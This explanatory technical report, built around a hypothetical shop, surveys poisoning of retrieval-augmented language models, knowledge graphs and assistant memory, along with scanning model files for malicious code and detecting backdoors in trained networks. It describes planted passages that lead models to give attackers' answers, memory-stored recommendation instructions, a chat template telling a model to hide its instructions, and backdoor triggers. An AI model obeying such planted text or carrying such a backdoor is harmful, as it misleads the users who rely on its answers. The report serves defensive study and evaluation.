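F-Secure's *New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated* describes an experiment of this kind with Twitter data. The security company's researchers trained simple recommenders on who retweeted whom, added invented retweets, retrained them and checked which accounts they now suggested to a small control group. A very few invented retweets were enough to promote a chosen account. The researchers couldn't tell how closely their recommenders resembled Twitter's own, and the work is several years old, so it is better evidence for how the attack works than for how well it would work on a large platform today.

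### Text planted for retrieval

An attacker can get planted text to customers without fake accounts by writing a passage whose embedding is close to that of a question customers often ask.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the embedding of "Which kettle is the quietest?" is (4, 3).

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
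|---|---|---|
| Planted page that praises kettle C | (15, 8) | 84 / (5 × 17) = 0.99 |
| Magazine test of ten kettles | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Manual for kettle A | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |

If the software fetches two passages, the language model receives the planted page and the magazine test but not the manual. The planted page ranks first because its wording resembles the question, whether or not its claims are true.

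To work, a planted passage must resemble the question, and the language model must also take its answer from that passage. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built each planted text from two parts, one for each requirement. The first part could be the question itself. For the second, a language model wrote a passage that presented a false answer as ordinary information, typically within two or three attempts.

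The researchers assumed an attacker who could add texts to the store but couldn't read it or send questions to the language model that used it. They chose 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test with about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, and picked a wrong answer for each. They planted five texts per question and had the retriever fetch five passages for each one. PaLM 2, a Google language model, gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. The attack also succeeded for 99 per cent of questions on a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91 per cent on one of 8.8 million.

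The comparison attacks show why both parts of the planted text matter. When the researchers planted only the question, the retriever fetched the text every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in 3 per cent of cases. When they planted only the false information, the retriever fetched about half the planted texts and the attack succeeded in 69 per cent of cases.

However, the experiment's design favoured the attacker. The number of planted texts equalled the number of passages the retriever fetched, and 96 per cent of the planted texts were retrieved, so the model received almost nothing else. *PoisonedRAG* works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduces a rival attack called CorruptRAG.

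### What happens when there are more correct passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks under the same conditions. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the version of PoisonedRAG that reuses the question's wording succeeded on 62 per cent of the Natural Questions set, compared with 97 per cent in the original test. They attribute the difference mainly to the change of language model, because PaLM 2, used in the original test, is no longer available.

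The researchers then added more passages that contained the right answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11 per cent with a medium number of additions and to 3 per cent with a large number. In the original collection, most questions had only one correct passage among the five that the retriever fetched, so there was little to contradict the planted ones. A version of CorruptRAG, which tries to make each planted text as effective as possible, succeeded more often after the additions. Its success rate was 88 per cent on the original collection, 50 per cent on the medium one and 20 per cent on the large one.

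The shop is therefore most at risk with questions that few passages answer. The manual, the product page and dozens of reviews may all state whether a popular kettle works on an induction hob, but a new kettle may have only a description from its supplier, who may be the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also tried seven defences. The table gives results for PoisonedRAG on the original collection.

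| Defence | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% |
| Reword the question before searching | 62% | 25% |
| Remove passages with unusual wording (high perplexity) | 60% | 27% |
| RobustRAG, which answers from passages separately and combines the results | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and changes how the model uses the rest | 5% | 68% |

The three defences not shown in the table reduced the attack's success by at most five percentage points. Looking for strange wording fails because a language model wrote the planted texts in fluent prose. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that an attacker fully controls a passage's wording, so can easily get around a defence that examines only the wording.

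TrustRAG did much better, but it probably also prevents some correct answers. Under another attack, which failed even without a defence, the system answered correctly 99 per cent of the time without TrustRAG and 82 per cent with it. A shop that used TrustRAG might stop most planted answers but give more customers a wrong answer or none.

Retrieval by dot product was also easier to attack than retrieval by cosine, especially for an attacker who knew the retriever. In the kettle example, the dot product is the number above the line in the table's calculations. By that measure the manual (56) beats the magazine test (24), but only because its list contains larger numbers. Doubling every number in a passage's embedding doubles the dot product and leaves the cosine unchanged, so an attacker can also raise a dot-product score by making the numbers larger.

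All ten language models in the benchmark, which date from early 2025 or before, were vulnerable, though Claude resisted much better than the others. Newer models may do better or worse. A system that searched only when it needed to was also harder to attack, because it read fewer planted passages. That wouldn't help the shop much, since a language model can't know the current catalogue without looking it up.

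### False facts in a knowledge graph

A false statement in a knowledge graph can produce further false statements, because software often derives new facts from the stored ones. The shop's graph might contain this rule, in which k is a kettle, b a type of base and h a type of hob:

(k, has base, b) and (b, suitable for, h) ⇒ (k, suitable for, h).

Suppose 40 kettles have base B7, which doesn't work on induction hobs. If a supplier's data sheet wrongly lists B7 as working on them, and a program adds this one link to the graph, the rule produces 40 false facts. Customers who filter for induction kettles then see all 40. An engineer who looks up any one of them finds a correct link to its base and a valid rule, and has to check the link from the base to induction hobs to find the mistake.

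The damage depends on where the false link is. A wrong colour for one kettle affects only that product, but a wrong property of a shared part, a brand or a category affects everything connected to it.

Many graphs also import facts from public sources. Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph related to Wikipedia, and its volunteers correct many bad edits. But a false edit can still spread if somebody copies the data before it is corrected. If the shop imports brand information at noon and a volunteer corrects an error in it at one o'clock, the shop's graph keeps the false version until the next import. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Comparable evidence for Wikidata is hard to find.

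*KEPo* (2026) studies systems in which a language model reads documents and builds the graph itself. These systems group closely linked facts into communities and retrieve a whole community to answer a question. A bare false statement may have few links to the genuine facts, and so little influence. *KEPo* therefore plants texts that mention the true fact and present the false one as a later development. For example, a text might say that a base was once unsuitable for induction hobs but that a new version works. The system then links the false fact to the real ones and retrieves both, and the language model tends to use the one that appears newer. Texts shorter than about 60 words or word pieces worked poorly because they had too little room to describe both facts.

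This is awkward for the shop because products change and the newest information is usually right. A rule that rejected every update would keep out the false fact but also many true ones.

### Manipulated answers on the public web

*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes how BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a planted page could influence public AI services. He published an article on his own website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the written answers above its search results) were repeating the claim.

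Germain chose a subject on which probably nothing contradicted him, like a question with no correct passage in the benchmark. His single test can't show how a planted page would do against hundreds of genuine ones. But the BBC also reported similar tactics for medical supplements and retirement finances, where a false answer could harm people.

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies so that the definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Gizmodo reports that the definition hadn't mentioned AI before. PPC Land (2026) points out that the change applies existing rules and adds no new ones, and Google also called it a clarification. If Google detects that a site breaks the policies, it may rank the site lower or remove it from the results.

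Companies also pay for this kind of influence. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing or placing content so that AI services will cite it. Some of it is ordinary marketing, such as a clearer product page. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on sites where anyone can post. Across nine AI answer services from the United States and China, between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it.

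On eight of the services, answers named the network's clients 52 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the leading companies in each category. Some of those clients might have been named even without the articles. The share of cited pages is stronger evidence because it shows that the services were using the network's material.

Pages with user comments are useful to attackers because they may already rank well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines AI agents that run many searches and write a report. Some pages, such as popular Reddit discussions, appear in the results of many searches, so text added to one of them can reach the answers to many questions.

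### Instructions stored in an assistant's memory

Attackers can also influence the recommendations one person receives without changing the web or the search index. Many AI assistants have a memory feature that saves a user's preferences and adds them to later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies trying to insert their own names into this memory, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

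The companies placed "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each was a link that opened an assistant with a prefilled request. The visitor expected a summary, but the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saved this instruction, it could affect an answer weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button.

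Microsoft's researchers looked at links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the requests put whole passages of advertising into the memory. Free tools for making the buttons were available, and their makers advertised them as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

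Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Its search covered links in emails, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

A company can search its email and web logs for links that open an assistant with a request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search misses requests that use other words and picks up harmless ones. Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. If a stored instruction made a customer's assistant favour kettle C, nobody at the shop could see it, because the shop's own index and ranking would be unchanged.

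### Accounts that act together

Tang and colleagues conclude that to counter coordinated posting, platforms need to examine the accounts behind it as well as the text. The same applies to ratings and clicks. A shop can learn very little from a single five-star rating, but it may detect coordination when thirty accounts rate the same unusual products.

Suppose five little-known products each have reviews from 1 per cent of customers. If customers chose independently, the chance that a particular customer had reviewed all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If thirty accounts have reviewed all five, they are almost certainly connected.

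The connection may be innocent, though. The shop might have sold the five products as a set, or a cookery teacher might have recommended them to a class. F-Secure's researchers had the same difficulty on Twitter, where groups of ordinary users also agree to share each other's posts.

Unit 42's *Bots, Bread and the Battle for the Web*, an opinion piece from a security company's research team, recommends looking for shared internet addresses, similar timing and clusters of sites that link to one another. It gives no figures for how well these signs work. A shared address may belong to a university with many real users, and a botnet on thousands of home computers has thousands of addresses. Attackers can also pay real people, whose accounts have ordinary histories, to write one review each.

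### Sudden changes

An alarm for unusual activity is easier to build. If a kettle averages 40 clicks a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 8, the shop might set the alarm at 64 clicks, which is three standard deviations above the average.

A mention on television could bring 500 honest visitors in an evening and set off the alarm. Across a large catalogue, such false alarms can far outnumber the real ones. If the shop has 10,000 products and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an honest surge on any day, staff will get about ten false alarms a day. With one real attack every ten days, they would investigate about 100 honest surges for each attack, even if the alarm caught every attack.

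Staff can check what happened after the clicks. If a television programme sent people to the kettle, viewers are likely to search for it by name and some will buy it, whereas a simple bot will not buy anything. But a sold-out kettle also gets clicks without sales, and a seller can produce both clicks and sales by buying their own stock.

If the shop automatically penalises every suspicious surge, it will harm honest sellers whose surge was only good luck. A seller could also attack a rival by flooding the rival's kettle with obviously fake ratings and waiting for the shop to remove the kettle from the results.

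If the shop recalculates the average each week, an attacker can avoid the alarm by starting with two extra clicks a day and slowly adding more. The extra clicks raise the average, and the alarm threshold rises with it.

### Test queries and older indexes

Engineers can watch the results instead of the traffic. They can run the same 200 searches every day and compare the top ten products with the day before. For written answers, they need to run each question several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently even when the system hasn't changed.

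This check can detect only attacks that affect searches on the list and begin after the first run. If customers make 50,000 different searches and an attacker targets one of them, a random list of 200 has a 0.4 per cent chance of including it. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing searches that are worth money to a seller, such as "best kettle". If the planted page was already in the index at the first run, its effect will look normal.

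Checking one service's sources also reveals little about another's. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and the language model Gemini on 11,500 queries. The average Jaccard similarity between their sources was below 0.2. This measure is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both, so two lists of ten with three in common would score 3/17, or 0.18. A company that checks only ordinary search results for false claims about its products could miss most of the pages behind the AI answers. Deep-research agents are even harder to monitor because they write their own searches, which can find pages that the user's original question would not.

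When a test result changes, engineers who have kept last week's index can look for the cause by running the same search on both versions with the same embedding model and ranker. If kettle C comes first only with the new index, the cause is probably in the new or altered documents. If it comes first with both, they can swap in last week's ranker and repeat the search.

An old index also makes the search for planted text manageable. Suppose the index has a million passages and 2 per cent change each day. Nobody can read 20,000 passages a day, but a program can compare the two indexes and list the few new passages that have entered the top five for an important query. The list won't show whether those passages are false, and it will include legitimate ones, such as text from a new product page. If engineers updated the embedding model in the same week, every embedding will have changed and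 the two indexes will be much harder to compare. A service that searches the live web may have no old index of its own.

### From an answer back to its passages

If a customer complains about a wrong answer, the shop can find the cause most quickly by checking a record of the passages the language model received. The shop needs to save the text as well as the web address, because the page may have changed since. Some sites also use cloaking, showing one text to a search engine's program and another to human visitors, so an engineer who opened the page might never see the planted sentence.

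The record shows what the model received but not which passage led to the answer. To find out, engineers can remove one passage, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. This test fails against an attack like PoisonedRAG, where several planted texts make the same claim. If four of the five passages are false, removing one false passage leaves three, and the answer probably stays the same.

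Engineers would have to remove passages in groups. Five passages can form 31 groups, which is manageable for one complaint, but 20 passages can form more than a million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) is an attempt at a better method. Citations in a written answer are a useful starting point, but a language model can cite one passage and take its claim from another.

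Some systems try to judge the passages before the model writes anything. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) sorts each search result into one of three groups. The model may use the first as evidence, may fall back on the second if it has nothing better, and must ignore the third. Without the second group, the system would have to discard honest marketing or accept some manipulation.

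A detector may give planted passages higher suspicion scores than honest ones on average, but the shop still has to decide whether a score of 0.6 is high enough to remove a passage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoned retrieval, takes its title from this problem. A threshold that suits product manuals may remove half the customer reviews, since honest reviewers also repeat each other and use phrases like "best kettle ever".

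## How is malicious code found in packages and model files?

Suppose an engineer at the shop wants to try a new ranker whose weights are in a pickle file. Loading the file would run any malicious code in it. A scanner tries to detect such code before the engineer loads the file, either by reading the file without executing it or by loading it on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

A scanner can look for functions that are on a forbidden list, or for functions that are not on a permitted list. It can analyse what the code would do with the functions it calls. It can also run the file in isolation and record which files, programs and network addresses the code uses.

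### Lists of functions

A pickle file contains the name of each Python function it needs, so a scanner can collect the names without running the file's instructions. Some scanners raise an alarm when they find a name on a denylist of forbidden functions, such as the function that starts other programs. The free scanner ModelScan works mainly this way. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also has a list of permitted functions and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list.

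The makers of a denylist have to think of every dangerous function in advance, and Python's libraries contain many functions that can run code as a side effect. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best of the four scanners they tested missed 89 per cent of them. A scanner also has to find the pickle data before it can check the function names in it. Five widely used AI libraries load such data in 22 ways, and existing scanners missed 19 of these completely. The researchers reported the gaps to the scanners' makers.

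A longer denylist catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. Attackers can use the function getattr, which looks up part of an object by its name, but rebuilding a YOLO model from its file also requires it. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but all 21 turned out to be harmless, and most were fine-tuned YOLO models. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, were labelled "caution", which is so common that engineers may stop reading the warnings.

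An allowlist blocks every function that nobody has approved. PyTorch's default loading command works this way, so an attacker can use only approved functions. But harmless models often need functions that aren't on the list. The scanner Fickling permits only a few basic functions by default, and in a test by Qin and colleagues it flagged 99.5 per cent of the harmless files it managed to scan. PickleBall instead tailors the list to each type of model, using a library's source code to work out which functions that type needs. In its developers' own evaluation, it still prevented 51 of 252 harmless models from loading, including 36 of 51 YOLO models.

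Lists of functions are less useful for packages. A gateway library such as LiteLLM has to read keys from environment variables and send requests to outside servers, and the malicious code added in March 2026 did both too. Comparing releases can reveal more. LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a startup file that earlier releases lacked, and that version had no matching release on GitHub. A scanner such as Trivy, which searches for known weaknesses, can't recognise a malicious release until somebody reports it.

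### Working out what the code would do

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses a suspicious function. It lets the normal AI library open the file but takes over before the pickle instructions run. It then runs the routine instructions itself. If an instruction would import or call a function outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO records it without running it.

The full record averages about 3,000 steps. DITTO keeps the roughly 400 connected to a suspicious function and sends them to a language model, which classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious and gives a reason. The language model should classify a file as likely benign if it uses getattr to fetch part of a YOLO detector, and as likely malicious if it passes a string of the attacker's code to a function that executes it.

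In tests on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs and flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7 per cent. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but it flagged 28.7 per cent of the harmless ones. DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a quarter of a second or less.

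Qin and colleagues built PickleBench themselves, partly from files that had caused trouble for other scanners. Nine of the malicious files came from research on scanners' blind spots, including two that the team made. PickleBench also includes the 21 files wrongly labelled "unsafe", although they add only about two percentage points to PickleScan's false-alarm rate.

DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified every file correctly. An operator who switched language models to save money could lose about a quarter of the detections.

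In 7 of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the language model described harmless behaviour but still gave the verdict "likely malicious". An attacker could also put text in a file to make the language model classify the code as safe. Qin and colleagues tried this once and it failed, but one attempt is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) proposes a similar check for TensorFlow models that have already passed an ordinary scan. A language model notes which operations stored in the file could read or write files or use the network, then looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and sending its contents elsewhere. The paper reports no test set, detection rate or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot compare the proposal with DITTO.

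### Running the file in isolation

A program must make a system call, a request to the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads a model, gives it invented input and records the system calls.

Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls. With an earlier monitoring method, 84 per cent of the flagged models were reportedly false alarms because it couldn't separate harmless calls from harmful ones. A later method, ModelShield, labels each call with the step that caused it, and the label carries over to any other program the model starts. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. In one pattern, the model reads a login key, connects to an outside address and sends data. Reading the key alone doesn't set off an alarm.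 ModelShield also checks that the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read.

Disguising the code doesn't help an attacker much here, because the operating system receives the same calls either way. In one test, ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion methods. Ali and Case wrote the samples for 25 of these to access a private login key, so the test is stronger evidence that ModelShield can detect disguised code than that it can recognise a wide range of harmful actions.

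ModelShield also found the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell. The hub's own scanners had not flagged the model, and it had been downloaded 108 times by then. A much simpler check of the file size would also have raised suspicion, because the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes and a real model of that kind would need about 300 megabytes.

Monitoring detects malicious code only if the harmful action happens during the test. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it misses code that needs Windows. It can also miss code that waits for a certain date or input. An isolated test of LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have found the theft only if it loaded the proxy server. A test of the Mir2k models would have had to include running the suggested PowerShell command.

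Some malware also checks whether it is being analysed. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the password-stealing program behind the fake OpenAI repository looked for virtual machines and other signs of an isolated test. The repository's script, loader.py, fetched its next command from a public text-sharing page, and the attackers could change that command without touching the repository. A scan of the repository's files could therefore have flagged the script but not the program it would download. A scanner that opened only model files would have missed the script too.

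Running every model also takes time. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can check about 4,856 models a day. If each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories held one model, one copy would take 674 days to check them all.

### Why the same scanner gets different scores

Ali and Case compared seven tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that the PickleBall team had collected. The tools included ModelAudit, which relies on rules about suspicious content, and DynaHug, which learns what normal loading looks like and flags anything unusual. These files provide a fairer test of ModelShield than files collected by its own makers would, though PickleBall had the advantage of being tested on its own team's collection.

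| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| DynaHug | Monitoring | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Monitoring | 47 | 0 |

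ModelShield's result of 47 is low partly because many of the files it missed did no harm. Of the 37 misses, 23 ran without doing anything malicious, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four others were broken or incomplete, four needed Windows, and one was in the malicious group by mistake. The remaining five needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers had installed it. Whether a file that prints "hacked" should count as malicious depends on the purpose of the scan. The shop would want to reject it, since the publisher has shown that the file can run code.

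Fickling's results depend heavily on the test. It caught 2 of 84 malicious files here, where it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format, but in Qin and colleagues' test it missed only 1.2 per cent of the malicious files it finished scanning. PickleScan's results also vary between tests. It flagged 16 of the 252 harmless files in the table. Qin and colleagues' benchmark contains almost the same files, and their totals imply that PickleScan flagged about 95 of them. The two teams may have counted its milder warnings differently.

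Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 recent models from three hubs and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Of the other scanners, ModelScan recognised the fewest of these 41 models (12) and ModelAudit the most (38). ModelShield necessarily has a perfect score on them because it was used to find them.

The researchers ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models to look for attacks that ModelShield had missed. Together they flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

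### Scanning chat templates

A scanner built to find malicious code can miss a chat template that changes the model's answers. The example check in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* runs the template in a sandbox and reports a problem only if the template tries something the sandbox forbids. It would not report a template that adds "always recommend kettle C" to the conversation, because the sandbox allows that. The check also runs the template without any messages, so it would not reveal an instruction that is added only when the user writes a particular word.

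This gap also affects the hub. Pillar Security reports that its poisoned test files passed every automated scan Hugging Face applied.

*Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models from Hugging Face, looked for templates that could run code and templates that could change the model's answers. The tool converts each template into a tree that shows its structure, and never runs the template. It flags a template as dangerous if the template tries to reach the operating system, contains invisible characters, or adds an instruction only when a message has certain content. The audit found 20 dangerous templates that could run code and four that could change answers. One of the four inserted a link into answers and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

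A later count on the tool's PyPI page, where it is named *c4nary*, covers 192,032 repositories and 137,698 templates. It lists 28 dangerous templates, of which 24 could run code and four, the same number as before, could change answers. All 28 appear to be tests or research samples. The code can run only in programs that don't sandbox templates, and JFrog lists Ollama and llama-cpp-python (from version 0.2.72) among the safe programs.

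The tool's maker reports no false alarms among the 28, based on its own review. That figure excludes milder warnings, which affected 0.29 per cent of templates in earlier tests. At that rate, 137,698 templates would produce about 400 warnings for somebody to read. The audit also can't show how many malicious templates the tool missed. The tool's maker acknowledges that it can miss a hidden instruction in unfamiliar wording. The rule about message content wouldn't have matched the Mir2k templates either, because they added their instruction to every conversation.

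In January 2026, Splunk researchers downloaded only the start of each file, where the template is, for about 156,000 GGUF models. Many models share a template, so after removing duplicates they had roughly 50 to read. They were most concerned about differences between the template on a model's public page and the one inside its file. They found some, usually introduced when somebody adapted the model for other software, but no malicious templates.

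Splunk's test would miss a publisher who put the same poisoned template in both places. That may be one reason it found nothing while *Canary* found 24 templates, though some of those may also have been uploaded after January. The surveys also disagree about how many GGUF models have a template at all. Splunk reported that nearly all do, but the *c4nary* count found no template in 52,378 of the repositories it could read, more than a quarter of them.

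After finding the Mir2k models, Düzgün released a free scanner called GGUF Radar. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, it checks the template and the rest of the file for hidden programs without starting the model.

### Five in three million

Scanners have the same problem as the shop's click alarms, because most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Let N be the number of repositories, m the number of malicious ones, and f the share of clean repositories that the scanner wrongly flags. If it catches every malicious repository, the share of its alarms that are real is

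m / (m + f(N − m)).

Düzgün's scan covered 3,273,389 items, of which five were malicious. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise 3,273 false alarms, so about one alarm in 656 would be real. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, there would be nearly 23,000 false alarms, although DITTO reads only pickle files and couldn't do this scan.

Düzgün found five malicious repositories, but the true number could be higher. If there were 500 and the scanner caught them all, about 13 per cent of its alarms would be real. ModelShield's 41 discoveries among 105,000 Hugging Face models suggest a much higher rate, about one in 2,600, but Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

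The same problem appeared in practice when they checked the alarms by hand. They had to review all 565 to find the 8 that were real, or about one in 71.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.99²⁵², or about 8 per cent. Across the whole hub, the same rate would mean more than 32,000 false alarms.

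A second scanner can reduce the number of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean repositories and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, only about 33 of the 3,273 would remain. But scanners that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", so requiring all three to agree would not have cleared any of them. A list-based scan followed by monitoring should work better, provided that nobody treats a test run that shows nothing suspicious as proof that the file is safe.

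The shop has an easier task than the hub. If it tries ten new models a year, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about one a century. Even PickleScan's rate of 28.7 per cent would give the engineer only about three false alarms a year, who could reject each flagged file without investigating it and look for a safetensors copy. That copy could still contain a learned backdoor, which none of these scanners can detect.

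## How is a hidden backdoor found in a trained network?

An engineer who tries many inputs and watches for odd results can still miss a learned backdoor, because there are far too many possible triggers to test them all.

Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², different five-token triggers, and a computer testing a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all. A trigger can also be a topic instead of a fixed string. For example, a model can learn to change its answers whenever the conversation turns to classical music, and nobody can list every possible sentence about classical music to test them.

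Researchers therefore try to calculate the trigger instead of guessing it, or look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the network.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, calculates triggers for image classifiers. Suppose the shop uses a classifier to sort suppliers' photos into kettles, toasters, pans, whisks and scales. To make a clean classifier mistake every photo for a kettle, somebody would have to change a large part of each one. If the classifier has a backdoor for "kettle", a small sticker in the corner is enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* calls this a "shortcut" to the attacker's class.

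The program takes one class t at a time and looks for the smallest change that turns every photo into that class. The change consists of a mask m, which sets how strongly to alter each pixel, and a pattern p, which sets the new colours. A photo x becomes x′ = (1 − m)x + mp. The program adjusts m and p to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The first part is the classification loss, which is small when the classifier f outputs t. The second part adds up the values in the mask, so it grows with the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily size is penalised. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

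Suppose the smallest masks have sizes of 12 for kettles, 60 for toasters, 64 for pans, 66 for whisks and 70 for scales. The median is 64, and the distances from it are 52, 4, 0, 2 and 6. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 4. Each class then gets an anomaly index,

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Kettles score 8.8 and scales score 1.0. The program flags kettles because their score is above the usual cut-off of 2 and their mask is small.

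The method can also flag clean classifiers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that, for some classes, one small change makes even a clean model assign nearly any image to that class. On one standard image dataset, the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a real trigger, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* notes that it works less well when the trigger is large. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that this family of methods assumes a trigger that works on inputs from any class, which would not be true of a sticker that made a model label toasters as kettles but had no effect on other objects.

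The shop's photo classifier needs five searches, one for each class. A language model has no such short list of outputs to check, because an attacker could choose any reply. Words are also harder to search than pixels because they can't be changed gradually. A program can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether the loss falls, but it can't move a word slightly from "kettle" towards "toaster".

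### Activations

When a network processes an input, its middle layers produce lists of numbers called activations. If the shop has the classifier's training data, it can use a method called activation clustering, which records the activations of every photo labelled "kettle" and sorts them into two groups. Real kettles tend to produce similar activations. Toasters that an attacker marked with a sticker and labelled "kettle" may form a separate, small group, because the network learned to recognise them by the sticker.

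A related method, spectral signatures, uses the same data to score each photo by how far its activations lie from the average, measured along the direction in which the activations vary most. The score for photo i is (v · (aᵢ − ā))², where aᵢ is the photo's activations, ā is the average over all the photos and v is that direction. The photos with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that both methods need the poisoned training data. A shop that downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have that data.

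A probe can work without that data. Researchers collect activations from examples of good and bad behaviour and calculate a direction v that separates them. For each new prompt, they compute a · v, where a is the prompt's activation, and a high score suggests that the model is about to behave badly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to build such a probe without reference to any particular trigger. But the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before deployment.

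A behaviour triggered by a backdoor may also look different inside the network from the same behaviour when it occurs normally. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. Similarly, a probe trained to detect a ranker's ordinary bias towards a brand could miss a backdoor that produces the same bias through a different internal mechanism.

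Researchers who already know the trigger can find its traces much more easily. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a tool that splits activations into separate features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But some of those features only responded to the trigger and did not control the model's subsequent behaviour.

### Comparison with the original model

If a suspicious model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an engineer can investigate what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways to do this on five backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The engineer in their scenario has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data.

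Their best method subtracts one model's weights from the other's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original.

It then finds the directions in which this difference changes the network's internal signal most, and translates each into a ranked list of words. One of the backdoors made the model talk about whales, so "whale" should appear near the top.

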